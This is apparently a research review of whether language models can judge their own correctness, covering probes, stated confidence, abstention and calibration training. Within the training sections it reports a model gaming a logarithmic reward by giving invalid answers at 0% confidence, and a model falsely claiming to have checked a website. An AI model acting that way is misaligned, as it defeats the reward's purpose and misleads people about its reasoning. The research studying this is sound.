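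The exclusion is especially important for reasoning models, because their confidence at the end of a trace always follows an attempt. Moran and Whiting argue that their result favours computation over introspection as the explanation for the calibration Yoon's team measured. But a model could work through a problem and then evaluate its work using signals that outsiders lack. The pairwise test doesn't address this, because it covers judgments about ability, not about the quality of a finished answer.

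### Probes on questions where models differ

A model's activations might contain private knowledge of its reliability even if the model doesn't state it. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a target model would answer a question correctly. One probe used the target's own activations at the last token of the question, before it answered. Others used the activations of a different model given the same question. The main experiment covered Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on three sets of factual questions and two sets of math questions.

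On the full test sets, the outside probes generally did as well as the target's own. Ashuach and colleagues point out that this result could hide private knowledge, because two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. If Gemma's activations show that Gemma will answer correctly, a probe can use them to predict that Llama will too. They therefore scored the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other wrong.

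The table shows the AUROC of the target's own probe minus that of the best outside probe on these questions. The figures are averages over layers and come from a follow-up that added the larger Qwen3-32B as both a target and an outside model.

| Target model | Mintaka (facts) | TriviaQA (facts) | HotpotQA (facts) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.023 | 0.034 | 0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.032 | 0.018 | 0.020 | −0.011 |
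| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.000 | 0.022 | 0.015 | −0.009 |

The advantage on factual questions is statistically reliable for TriviaQA and HotpotQA, but for only one model on Mintaka. Ashuach and colleagues describe it as about 5%, meaning that the target's own probe closes about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe's AUROC and a perfect score. The advantage was almost absent in the network's first layers and grew in later ones, which would make sense if it came from the model retrieving a fact from memory.

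Even the target's own probe predicted very little on these questions. For Gemma on TriviaQA, an advantage of 0.034 closed 6.8% of the distance, which implies scores of about 0.50 for the outside probe and about 0.53 for Gemma's own. Neither probe would help much in deciding which answers to trust.

Selecting questions this way also lowers the outside probe's score. On every remaining question, Llama is right exactly when Gemma is wrong, so if the outside probe predicts Llama's correctness from signs that Gemma knows the answer, those signs will push it toward the wrong prediction. The gap between the probes therefore combines what Llama's activations show about Llama with what Gemma's show about Gemma. Both would be model-specific information, so the finding that such information exists still holds, but the gap may exaggerate how much of it Llama has.

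On MATH there was no advantage even where the models differed. Ashuach and colleagues think this is because success in mathematics depends on the structure of the problem, which any model can detect. Another possible explanation is that the probe read activations before the models wrote their working, which could run to 2,048 tokens. A mistake partway through may not be predictable from the question. Probing activations at the end of the working might give a different result.

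### Weak signals that models may not state

The two studies are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest, because Moran and Whiting tested models' statements, while Ashuach and colleagues read their activations. Activations can contain weak information about whether a model knows a fact, even when its yes-or-no answer doesn't reflect it. Other probes have also predicted correctness better than stated confidence did. An AUROC advantage of 0.02 or 0.03 could easily disappear in a single binary answer. Neither study found evidence that, before starting a math problem, models know more about their own chances of success than other models do.

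The two studies are not directly comparable. The probed models had 7 to 32 billion parameters, while many of the models that answered yes or no were much larger commercial systems. Nobody has shown that these larger models contain the same weak signal. Apart from the inline solves, both studies measured what a model knows before it properly attempts the question, so they provide little evidence about confidence after a long trace. Podolak and Verma's reader test covered that stage, but used only one outside reader.

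### Fame and knowledge

Much of the signal in the factual questions came from how familiar their subjects were. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, probes on the target model's activations kept about three-quarters of their above-chance performance on TriviaQA and HotpotQA. A model may have high confidence on any question about a famous name, including questions it can't answer correctly.

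*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* separates these two influences on stated confidence. It used 100 questions about very famous subjects and 100 about very obscure ones, with fame measured by Wikipedia page views. Models rated their confidence from 1 to 5 after seeing a document with a wrong answer. For most models, the study also had data on whether they had answered correctly without the document.

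GPT-4o's confidence correlated more strongly with fame (0.31) than with whether the model knew the answer (0.21). The same was true of Llama 4 Maverick (0.32 against 0.25) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.23 against 0.13). The two correlations were about equal in Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.38 and 0.39) and close in DeepSeek V3. The fame figure is a rank correlation and the knowledge figure compares two groups, so they aren't on exactly the same scale, and the contrast between GPT-4o and Claude is more informative than the gap within either model.

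Among the obscure subjects, fame no longer predicted confidence (correlation −0.005), but knowing the answer still did (0.134), accounting for about 2% of the variation. The study calls this genuine introspective access, but it did not check whether other models knew the same facts. An obscure politician's occupation may be easier for every model to recall or guess than the same person's birthplace, and confidence that followed this difference would again reflect how hard the questions are for all models.

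## Confidence before reasoning, and its use in decisions

Moran and Whiting asked models whether they could answer a question, while Yoon and colleagues asked how likely a finished answer was to be right. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, point out that these requests call for estimates of different quantities. Let $c$ be 1 if the model's answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Before reasoning, the model has only the question $x$, so it can estimate

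$$p_{\text{before}}=\Pr(c=1\mid x)$$

which is the share of its attempts at this question that would succeed. Afterwards it also has a trace $r$ and an answer $a$, and it can estimate whether this particular answer is right:

$$p_{\text{after}}=\Pr(c=1\mid x,r,a)$$

Suppose a model attempts one question ten times and answers correctly six times. Its calibrated confidence before reasoning is 60% on every attempt. In five of the attempts the model checks its result, and four of those answers are right, compared with two of the five unchecked answers. A model that takes this into account will state 80% confidence after the checked attempts and 40% after the others. The figures from before and after reasoning are both calibrated, and both average 60%, but they differ on every attempt.

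The confidence given before reasoning can't rank the six right answers above the four wrong ones, so its AUROC on this question is 0.5, and its Brier score is 0.24. The figures given after reasoning score 0.71 and 0.20. A model can therefore be expected to score better after reasoning simply because it has seen more, and a 60% estimate followed by a wrong answer isn't a mistake.

*When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) defines difficulty relative to a population of answerers, and confidence relative to one model and its response. One model might usually solve a question that another usually gets wrong, so even a confidence estimate given before reasoning can contain information specific to the model that gives it.

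### Before there is a trace

If confidence stated before reasoning predicts success, it must come from the question and whatever the model can infer from it using its weights, because there is no trace yet for the model to read.

This only works if the model hasn't already started solving the problem. The prompt in *Beyond Calibration* tells models not to solve it "at all" and simply to reflect on their confidence, but models may not comply. Moran and Whiting found that reasoning models often worked out the answer in what was meant to be a brief explanation. Some commercial models also write a hidden trace before their visible reply, so a "70%" that looks to the user like the first thing the model wrote may follow thousands of tokens of work.

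Kale limited the confidence replies of five open-weight models to 32 tokens, too few to write out most solutions. A model could still compute an answer internally, as in the self-simulation that Binder and colleagues proposed. Such internal computation is plausible for a trivia answer or a short sum, but much less so for a competition problem.

On math problems, these open models' confidence had an average AUROC of 0.59 before answering and 0.62 afterwards. For GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.77. Kale suggests that long solutions expose information that the question alone doesn't provide. On logic questions, however, the two commercial models ranked their answers better before solving (AUROC 0.73) than after.

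Some of the information available after the answer was already present in the open models' activations before it. Kale trained a predictor on activations from before the answer to match the estimates of a probe that read activations from after it. On factual questions, this predictor had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.70 for an ordinary probe on the same early activations and 0.76 for the later probe. In mathematics, the three figures were 0.65, 0.63 and 0.67. Going by these averages, the predictor closed at least half of the gap between the two probes without access to an attempted answer. The ordinary probe probably missed part of what the early activations contained because it was trained on whether single answers were right or wrong, which is a noisy measure of a model's chance of answering correctly.

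### Nine models that reported both

Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, asked nine models to rate their confidence before and after solving each of 100 problems involving text, code or images. Each model first gave a score from 0 to 1 and a short reason, under a prompt that forbade calculation. It then solved the problem and gave a second score in the same reply. The researchers sorted each model's scores into the lowest 30%, the middle 40% and the highest 30%. Accuracy generally rose from one band to the next, more regularly for the second score than for the first, though not in every model.

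The models differed widely, as six of them show:

| Model | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.661 | 0.762 | 0.158 | 0.171 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.718 | 0.756 | 0.165 | 0.298 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.764 | 0.873 | 0.495 | 0.408 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.751 | 0.829 | 0.369 | 0.455 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.818 | 0.737 | 0.465 | 0.528 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.534 | 0.655 | 0.466 | 0.518 |

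Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest ECEs of the nine models, 0.132 before solving and 0.112 after. It was also the most accurate, at 58%, which probably helped its ECE. Gemini 3 Flash's confidence scores ranked its answers better before solving than after, which shouldn't happen if the second score is based on the trace plus everything the first was based on. With 100 problems, though, the gap of 0.08 could be chance. The two scores also weren't independent, because the solving prompt repeated the model's first score and its reason for it.

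Cao and colleagues then compared confidence with the length of the reasoning. Anthropic's models often wrote less when their confidence was high, while several open-weight models wrote more. The researchers conclude that low confidence doesn't reliably lead to longer reasoning in any of the models. Their title goes further, since Anthropic's models often wrote less when confident, which is one way of acting on confidence.

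The second score is also of little use here. It comes after the reasoning, so it can't have set the length, and a model may state low confidence because the trace was long. It also isn't always sensible to reason longest where confidence is lowest. If a model doesn't know an obscure date, another thousand tokens are unlikely to help and would be better used on a problem it might solve. A model that allocated its reasoning this way could show no steady link between low confidence and length.

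### A program that acts on the scores

Since the models didn't reliably adjust their own effort, Cao and colleagues wrote a program to adjust it for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A small classifier, fitted to the model's scores on the 100 problems, decides after each attempt whether to accept the answer or try again, up to four attempts. On each new attempt, the model gets the earlier answers, their confidence scores and the reasons for those scores, but not the earlier traces. If there are several attempts, a separate run of the model reads them without the scores and selects one.

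On 1,859 problems from three benchmarks, accuracy rose from 48.3% with one attempt to 56.9% with an average of 2.4 attempts. Making four attempts at every problem and having a model choose the answer gave 53.7% accuracy and used nearly twice as much compute.

It's less clear how much of the gain came from the confidence scores. In a smaller test on 100 problems, a single attempt scored 44.0% and the full program 47.0%. A version that retried at random, with the same average number of attempts, scored 45.7%. The full program's 1.3-point lead over random retries means little in a sample this small. The scores did help the program decide when to stop. About 77% of the answers it accepted after one attempt were right, compared with 43% when it stopped at random.

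The scores were much less useful for comparing attempts at the same problem. Taking the most confident of four attempts was no more accurate than making a single attempt. Claude's confidence after solving had a standard deviation of 0.270 across problems, but the median standard deviation between attempts at the same problem was 0.048. It varied much less than the confidence of the model in the worked case above, which moved between 40% and 80% on one question. Claude's confidence after solving may still have been mostly an estimate of its chances on the question.

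This is what the shared-difficulty account predicts, although the result would look the same if confidence followed Claude's own knowledge of each topic. The setup may also exaggerate the effect. Claude could see the earlier confidence scores in later attempts and may have kept its new scores close to them. The program retried mainly where confidence was low, so many of the repeated attempts may all have been wrong, leaving little difference in correctness for the confidence scores to reflect.

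### Choosing not to answer

A program made the decisions in Cao's experiment. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether models themselves act on their confidence when they can decline to answer. They gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B 1,000 factual questions with four options each.

In the first phase, the models had to choose one of four answers. The researchers measured the token probability of the chosen answer, rescaled to match accuracy on other questions, and then asked the models to state their confidence by picking one of ten classes. Neither measure could reflect a decision to abstain, because abstaining wasn't yet possible. In the second phase, the researchers repeated the questions with a fifth option to abstain and prompted the models to be cautious.

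GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence from the first phase was a much better predictor of abstention than question difficulty, with a pseudo-$R^2$ (a rough measure of how much a predictor explains) of 0.106 compared with 0.019. Adding difficulty to a statistical model that already included confidence barely improved its predictions.

But difficulty here meant the share of 20 runs, with the options in shuffled order, in which GPT-4o answered correctly. This estimates $p_{\text{before}}$ for GPT-4o, not how hard a question is for models in general. The result for Gemma bears more directly on difficulty shared between models, because the main analysis of Gemma also used GPT-4o's success rate. Gemma's own confidence was again the stronger predictor of whether it would abstain, but GPT-4o's success rate still helped to predict this.

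GPT-4o's choices about which questions to answer followed its confidence, but only loosely. A pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.106 leaves most of the variation in those choices unexplained. GPT-4o got 69.1% of the questions it chose to answer right, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. On separate questions, its token probability separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.90. If the AUROC were the same here, and GPT-4o had withheld exactly its least confident answers, about 94% of the rest would have been right, assuming bell-shaped distributions of confidence.

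### Steering the decision

To test for a causal effect, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma's activations on 500 of the 1,000 questions. Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of them. Steering towards low confidence raised the abstention rate to 66.5% at the greatest strength, and steering towards high confidence reduced it to 7.0%.

The direction they used makes this less surprising. They derived it by comparing correct answers where the best option was far more probable than abstaining with correct answers where the two were closer, so the direction already included readiness to abstain. A further analysis attributed 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to the answer options, and 26% to a change in how the model turned confidence into a choice. But a rise in the probability of the abstention option is almost the same as a choice to abstain. The experiment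 shows that Gemma has an internal variable that controls abstention. To show that confidence in the answer controls it, the researchers would need a direction taken from the first phase, where the model couldn't abstain. They used the second phase because researchers normally derive steering directions in the context where they apply them.

The fourth phase provides better evidence of control, because the researchers changed the rule for abstaining without altering the activations. They told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and its first-phase confidence still predicted its choices about as strongly as the threshold did. It abstained more often than the instruction required. At 80% confidence, it abstained half the time when the threshold was only about 46%. The original wording had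 little effect on Gemma, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at the highest threshold.

Stated confidence predicted abstention in all four models even after controlling for token probability, although it was worse than token probability at separating right from wrong answers. The two measures correlated at only 0.3 to 0.4. Kumaran and colleagues think that a second-order evaluation, in Fleming and Daw's sense, may contribute to the decision, but they accept that the results don't establish this. They also found no sign that Gemma had privileged access to correctness. Its activations just before the answer separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.59, and any information about correctness beyond the two confidence measures did not help predict abstention.

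The researchers acknowledge that they tested models only on multiple-choice questions, answered without a written reasoning trace. They leave open whether similar control operates when a reasoning model decides to backtrack, check a step or abandon an approach. Steering may also be harder in those cases, because uncertainty builds up over a long trace instead of being concentrated at a single token.

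### Whether metacognition requires use

In Nelson and Narens's scheme, monitoring can occur without control. A model that gives 40% confidence and answers anyway may be monitoring itself accurately, especially if the prompt gave it no way to decline. Metacognition in the full sense also requires the model to use that monitoring to control what it does. Cao's program doesn't show such control in Claude, because a classifier outside the model decided when to retry. GPT-4o's response to instructed thresholds comes closer to showing it, since the model itself made the choice.

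A model's use of confidence in decisions is evidence against the view that its stated confidence is just a phrase it has learned to append, because such a phrase wouldn't be expected to predict abstention in a separate run. This evidence doesn't settle where the confidence comes from, since training could have taught the model both to state low confidence and to abstain when a topic looks obscure.

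Showing that a model uses its confidence to make decisions also doesn't establish which of the remaining accounts is correct. A model might decline to answer because the question would be hard for any model, or because its trace is full of rejected candidates. In either case, its confidence would guide its behaviour without any private signal. A model's decisions to abstain or keep checking would support the internal-signal account only if they tracked its errors more closely than the decisions of an equally capable reader given the same trace.

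## What training for calibration teaches

When developers train a reasoning model by reinforcement learning, they usually give a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. A wrong answer therefore gets the same reward at 99% confidence as at 10%, and a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from two paragraphs. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, but after training the ECE and the Brier score were both 0.37, and the AUROC was 0.50. A model that wrote "100%" after every answer would get the same figures. The researchers obtained the confidence by adding a phrase to finished responses. The model had never practised responding to this phrase, so the request itself might have caused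 the constant figure. But Finlay and colleagues got nearly the same result with a 7B model that had already learned to include a confidence figure in its responses. After training on correctness alone, its accuracy in mathematics was 78.9%, its ECE 0.211 and its AUROC 0.502.

### Adding confidence to the reward

To reward calibration as well, Damani and colleagues subtract a Brier penalty. Let $y$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $q$ be the stated confidence. The reward is

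$$R=y-(q-y)^2$$

At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. At 10% confidence, a wrong answer earns only −0.01.

Let $I$ be the information the model uses when it states its confidence, and let $p=\Pr(y=1\mid I)$ be the probability of being correct given that information. The expected Brier penalty is $(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$, so the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R\mid I]=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

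This is highest when $q=p$, where it equals $p^2$, so the model also earns more by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence earns 0, which is never better than a calibrated attempt.

Some other penalties lack this second property. With a logarithmic penalty, a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns a higher reward than a calibrated answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues tested this with a game in which the model sees up to five draws from five options and predicts the next one. Under the logarithmic penalty, the model learned to give an invalid answer at 0% confidence nearly every time, which resulted in perfect calibration and zero accuracy. With the Brier penalty, it kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time. On HotpotQA, the model trained with the logarithmic penalty did not fall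 into this pattern and reached 59.5% accuracy.

### Perfect calibration from one cue

The derivation works for any information $I$, including very crude information. Suppose that half of a model's traces contain hedges and lead to the right answer 40% of the time, while the other half contain none and are right 90% of the time. A model that only looks for hedges, and states 40% or 90% accordingly, has an ECE of 0. Its Brier score is

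$$\tfrac12(0.4\times0.6)+\tfrac12(0.9\times0.1)=0.165$$

compared with 0.2275 for a model that always states 65%. Its AUROC is 0.77. It gets these scores without checking a single step of its reasoning, so good calibration after training is weak evidence of self-monitoring.

A model with better information about whether its answers are right would get a higher reward. The average reward, accuracy minus the Brier score, is 0.42 for a constant confidence of 65%, 0.49 for the hedge rule and 0.65 for a model that always knows whether it is right. But a model can learn to rely on a cue that is easy to find and never learn to use the better information. Reinforcement learning also changes how the model writes its traces, so it could make hedges a more reliable cue.

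The hedge rule would fail on a task where hedged and unhedged traces were both right 65% of the time. A model using the rule would still state 40% confidence for hedged traces and 90% for unhedged ones, giving an ECE of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.5. A model that had learned to check its steps could still do well. Testing transfer to new tasks therefore helps distinguish the two when the cues that worked in training no longer predict correctness.

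### Training with missing evidence

Damani and colleagues trained their model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one relevant paragraph from a third of the questions and both relevant paragraphs from another third. The model wrote its reasoning and answer, then an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence score between 0 and 1. For comparison, they trained a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B as a classifier, which read the responses of the model trained for correctness and predicted whether each answer was right.

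| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA ECE | Other tasks: accuracy | Other tasks: AUROC | Other tasks: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, confidence from classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

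The Brier reward greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. On HotpotQA, though, the classifier, which read another model's text, ranked answers nearly as well.

The missing paragraphs gave both the model and the classifier an obvious cue. One question asked for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas. The model wrote that the paragraphs contained no direct information, guessed "French" and stated 40% confidence. Its AUROC was 0.80 on test questions with the same mix of missing paragraphs, but 0.69 on questions with both paragraphs present. The classifier's AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.66.

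The written analysis contributed less to calibration than the reward did. When the researchers told the calibration-trained model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. Prompting the correctness-trained model to write an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

The analysis can also give a poor explanation for a sensible confidence figure. When asked who won an oceanography award in 2018, the model gave an invented name with 25% confidence. Its analysis stated that the awarding society's website did not list the winner, although the model had not consulted any website. In a maths problem about five friends watching films, a version trained on mathematics failed to subtract some of the films that smaller groups had watched together. It gave 60% confidence and attributed the uncertainty to an ambiguity in the question, without mentioning the missed subtraction.

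In another experiment, the researchers started from the correctness-trained model and applied a Brier reward only to the analysis and confidence. The ECE fell to 0.08, but the AUROC was only 0.53. The Brier score was 0.24, about what the model would get by always stating its average accuracy. Discrimination may therefore have depended on training that also shaped the reasoning. Damani and colleagues suggest instead that the correctness-trained model was a poor starting point.

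They also trained classifiers of three sizes on responses from the correctness-trained model and from the Brier-trained one, after removing the stated confidence. The classifiers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did better with the Brier-trained model's responses, but the one with 7 billion did about equally well with both. Brier training seems to have made the useful cues easier to detect, though the largest classifier could already find them in the correctness-trained model's responses. This fits the trace-reading account, but the researchers did not compare the classifier's ranking with the Brier-trained model's own confidence in the same responses.

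### What carried over to other tasks

The averages for other tasks hide large differences between them:

| Test set | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.73 | 0.06 |
| SimpleQA | 12.1% | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| GPQA | 41.5% | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| MATH-500 | 45.4% | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| GSM8K | 86.3% | 0.74 | 0.20 |

If the model was overconfident throughout SimpleQA and underconfident throughout CommonsenseQA, its average confidence was about 46% on SimpleQA and 61% on CommonsenseQA. That is a difference of about 15 points, while accuracy differed by 79 points, so confidence adapted very little to the change in accuracy.

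The ranking of answers transferred better, with an AUROC of 0.73 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.51 for the base model. TriviaQA questions came without paragraphs, so the model must have learned more than to notice when one was missing. It could still have relied on expressions of doubt in the trace, because none of these test sets reverses the link between such wording and errors.

The trained confidence also varied between attempts at the same question. When the researchers sampled several answers per question and weighted each answer's vote by its stated confidence, the result was more accurate than a simple majority vote. If confidence depended only on the question, every vote would have the same weight and weighting would not change the result. So the question's difficulty can't fully explain this model's confidence, although another reader of the traces might have assigned similar weights.

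Transfer can also look better than it is. One version trained on mathematics often worked out the right answer to a non-mathematical question and then gave an unrelated number as its final answer. When the researchers added a warning to the prompt, its accuracy on other tasks rose from 43.8% to 49.8% and its AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.62. Some of the model's apparent skill at detecting errors may have come from obvious mistakes, such as a number given as the answer to a commonsense question.

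*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) argues that calibration training mostly improves how a model expresses a signal it already has. In its experiment, reinforcement learning reduced the ECE from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy hardly changed (34.5% to 35.8%). Always stating 35.8% would give a Brier score of 0.23, so the model had learned more than its average accuracy. But a newly learned response to cues in the text could produce the same improvement. To test whether the signal existed before training, researchers could train a probe on the original model's activations and see whether it predicts correctness as well as the trained model's confidence does.

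### Confidence labels that changed the reasoning

In Damani's experiments, the reward covered the reasoning as well as the confidence. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, trained a model only on its stated confidence and found that its reasoning changed anyway. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answer each GSM8K training problem ten times and used the share of correct answers as the confidence label. They then fine-tuned the model on its own responses, computing the loss only on the confidence tokens.

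On GSM8K test problems, ECE fell from 0.207 to 0.057 and AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.81. The model also began to check its work, using phrases such as "let me double-check". GPT-4.1 classified 20% of responses as containing such checks, up from under 1.5% before training. Average response length rose from 227 to 289 tokens, and the longest responses had the lowest confidence.

The training data contained no examples chosen to teach checking, and no label applied directly to the reasoning. But the same weights produce both the trace and the confidence, so training on confidence can still change the trace. Within a single response, the trace came first and could influence the confidence. The model may have checked its work because it was uncertain, or stated low confidence because it had just written a long trace full of checks.

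A control with randomly assigned labels helps separate these effects. Average length in the control was about 239 tokens, so most of the increase in length depended on labels that matched the model's success rate. The ECE still fell to about 0.11, roughly half its original value, even though the labels contained no information about individual problems. Much of the gain in calibration therefore didn't require the model to learn which problems it would get wrong. Jang and colleagues don't report the AUROC for this control.

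They also asked for confidence before the trace and found that it matched accuracy about as well. They conclude that confidence reflects internal uncertainty and doesn't depend much on the visible reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the model learned only how hard each problem was, since every attempt at a problem had the same label, whether it was right or wrong. Such a model would give the same confidence before and after reasoning. Comparing confidence on right and wrong attempts at the same problem would test this, as would asking another model to rate the problems.

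Transfer was uneven. Llama's AUROC was 0.73 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, but 0.63 on MATH-500. Training reduced the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's ECE on MATH-500 from 0.379 to 0.259 but left its AUROC at 0.60, so the model became less overconfident but no better at identifying its errors. The method may also be fragile, since *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports a negative result from a pre-registered attempt to train Gemma 3 4B on agreement between its samples, and a fix devised after that result.

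### Separate targets before and after reasoning

Finlay and colleagues used a method called CALIBER to train models with 7 and 30 billion parameters to state one confidence before reasoning and another after answering. The first was trained to match the model's success rate over 32 attempts at the problem, and the second to match whether the particular answer was right. On held-out mathematics problems, the 7B model's confidence after answering had an ECE of 0.028 and an AUROC of 0.806, compared with 0.092 and 0.753 for Damani's reward under the same conditions. For the 30B model, CALIBER had a slightly better ECE (0.022 against 0.029) but a slightly worse AUROC (0.797 against 0.807).

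The average confidence figures show how much each model changed its estimate:

| Questions and answers | 7B before | 7B after | 30B before | 30B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, right | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.936 | 0.868 |
| Mathematics, wrong | 0.626 | 0.545 | 0.912 | 0.646 |
| TriviaQA, right | 0.641 | 0.813 | 0.899 | 0.797 |
| TriviaQA, wrong | 0.514 | 0.540 | 0.885 | 0.525 |
| SimpleQA, right | 0.429 | 0.468 | 0.878 | 0.534 |
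| SimpleQA, wrong | 0.372 | 0.339 | 0.876 | 0.443 |

The 30B model's confidence before reasoning was nearly the same for questions it would get right and questions it would get wrong. On SimpleQA, this confidence was about 88%, but the model was right 5% of the time. Its confidence after answering was much more informative, so it must have used the trace, the answer or its own processing of them. The questions themselves may still have contained useful information. Finlay and colleagues explain that the reward for confidence before reasoning gives a weak training signal, which can cause the estimates to collapse to a few values.

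In the printed examples, the reasons for doubt are easy to see. In one problem, 196 people have flu after two rounds of infection, and the task is to find how many people each person infects per round. The 7B model set up the wrong equation, tried 13 and 14, and noted that neither gave 196. That failed check would make any competent reader of the trace doubt the model's answer of 14. The model also wrote that it was not certain and lowered its confidence from 80% to 30%.

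Another result shows how hard it is to infer self-assessment from a good AUROC. One comparison model stated its confidence only after answering, but it was trained on the success rate for the whole question, so right and wrong attempts at a question had the same label. Its AUROC was still higher than with Damani's answer-by-answer target in seven of the eight combinations of model size and test set. For the 30B model on GPQA, it was 0.733 compared with 0.618. A success rate is a less noisy label than a single right or wrong answer, which may explain the advantage. But confidence can evidently rank answers well without training to distinguish good from bad attempts at the same question.

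Finlay and colleagues also swapped the two targets, which worsened calibration on TriviaQA, GPQA and SimpleQA for both model sizes. They suggest that training on success rates teaches the model to base the first figure on the subject, format and difficulty of a question, so that it can use the second to assess the answer. They did not test this directly. Their new tasks change the subject and format, but they didn't control which cues in the trace go with errors or have an outside model read the traces.

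### Training that does not reward calibration

Reasoning training can change a model's confidence signals even when the training objective doesn't include calibration. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in three ways on the same mathematics problems. In supervised training, the model imitated correct reasoning traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. In reinforcement learning, it received rewards for correct answers. In on-policy distillation, it wrote its own traces and learned to match the larger model's probabilities for each token.

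They did not ask for stated confidence. Their measure at each position is

$$c_\ell=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{v\in V_k}\log p(v\mid s_\ell)$$

where $s_\ell$ is the text so far and $V_k$ contains the $k$ most probable next tokens. The value is high when the network concentrates its probability on one token. Before reasoning, they used the value for the first token of the response and tested whether it predicted which problems the model would solve by majority vote. After reasoning, they averaged the values over each trace and held a vote among only the most confident 10% of traces.

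| Model | AUROC before reasoning, four test sets | AUROC before reasoning, MATH-500 | Majority vote, all traces | Vote among top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.594 | 0.613 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised | 0.526 | 0.580 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 0.255 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| Distillation | 0.644 | 0.734 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

The reinforcement-learning model's first-token probability did contain information about difficulty, although Li and colleagues conclude that the model is poor at judging difficulty before it reasons. The model was more certain of its opening word on problems it would fail to solve. Its AUROC of 0.255 is therefore far below chance, and reversing the ranking would give 0.745, slightly better than the distilled model.

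The relationship between token confidence and correctness also changed over the course of a trace. On AIME 2024 problems, right and wrong traces from the reinforcement-learning model had similar confidence at first, and then confidence became higher in the right ones. In the distilled model, confidence started higher in the right traces but later became higher in the wrong ones. Treating high token confidence as a sign of correctness would therefore work at the end of the reinforcement-learning model's traces but mislead at the end of the distilled model's, although both models began with the same weights and trained on the same problems.

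Researchers could use the same kind of reversal to test stated confidence. They could train a model to state its confidence on traces where a token-level or verbal cue accompanies right answers, then test it on traces where that cue accompanies wrong ones. If its confidence still followed the cue, the model would have learned the cue. If its confidence still followed correctness, the model would have learned something that works even when the cue is reversed, though another reader of the traces might be able to learn it too.

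## Designing a test that separates the explanations

To separate the explanations, a single study would have to vary when the model states its confidence, which reasoning trace it has in its context, and which other models rate the same answer. Experiments so far have varied one or two of these at a time. The study would use an open-weight reasoning model because outside researchers can store and edit its full traces. The model would answer each question about ten times so that researchers could compare its right and wrong attempts at the same question.

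Researchers would ask the model for its confidence before the trace, after the trace but before the answer, and after the answer. They should collect each figure in a separate copy of the conversation, because a model may repeat an earlier figure that is still in its context. For the figure before the trace, they should also switch reasoning off and allow only a short reply, or the model may solve the problem first. They should score that figure against the share of attempts that succeed, and the later figures against whether the particular attempt succeeded.

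### Four versions of the trace

*When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) describes a useful procedure for this test. The researchers generated each trace once and reused it in every condition, so the comparisons involved identical text. They put the trace either in the model's own thinking block or in the user's message. Using both positions here would show how much the model's confidence depends on who appears to have written the trace.

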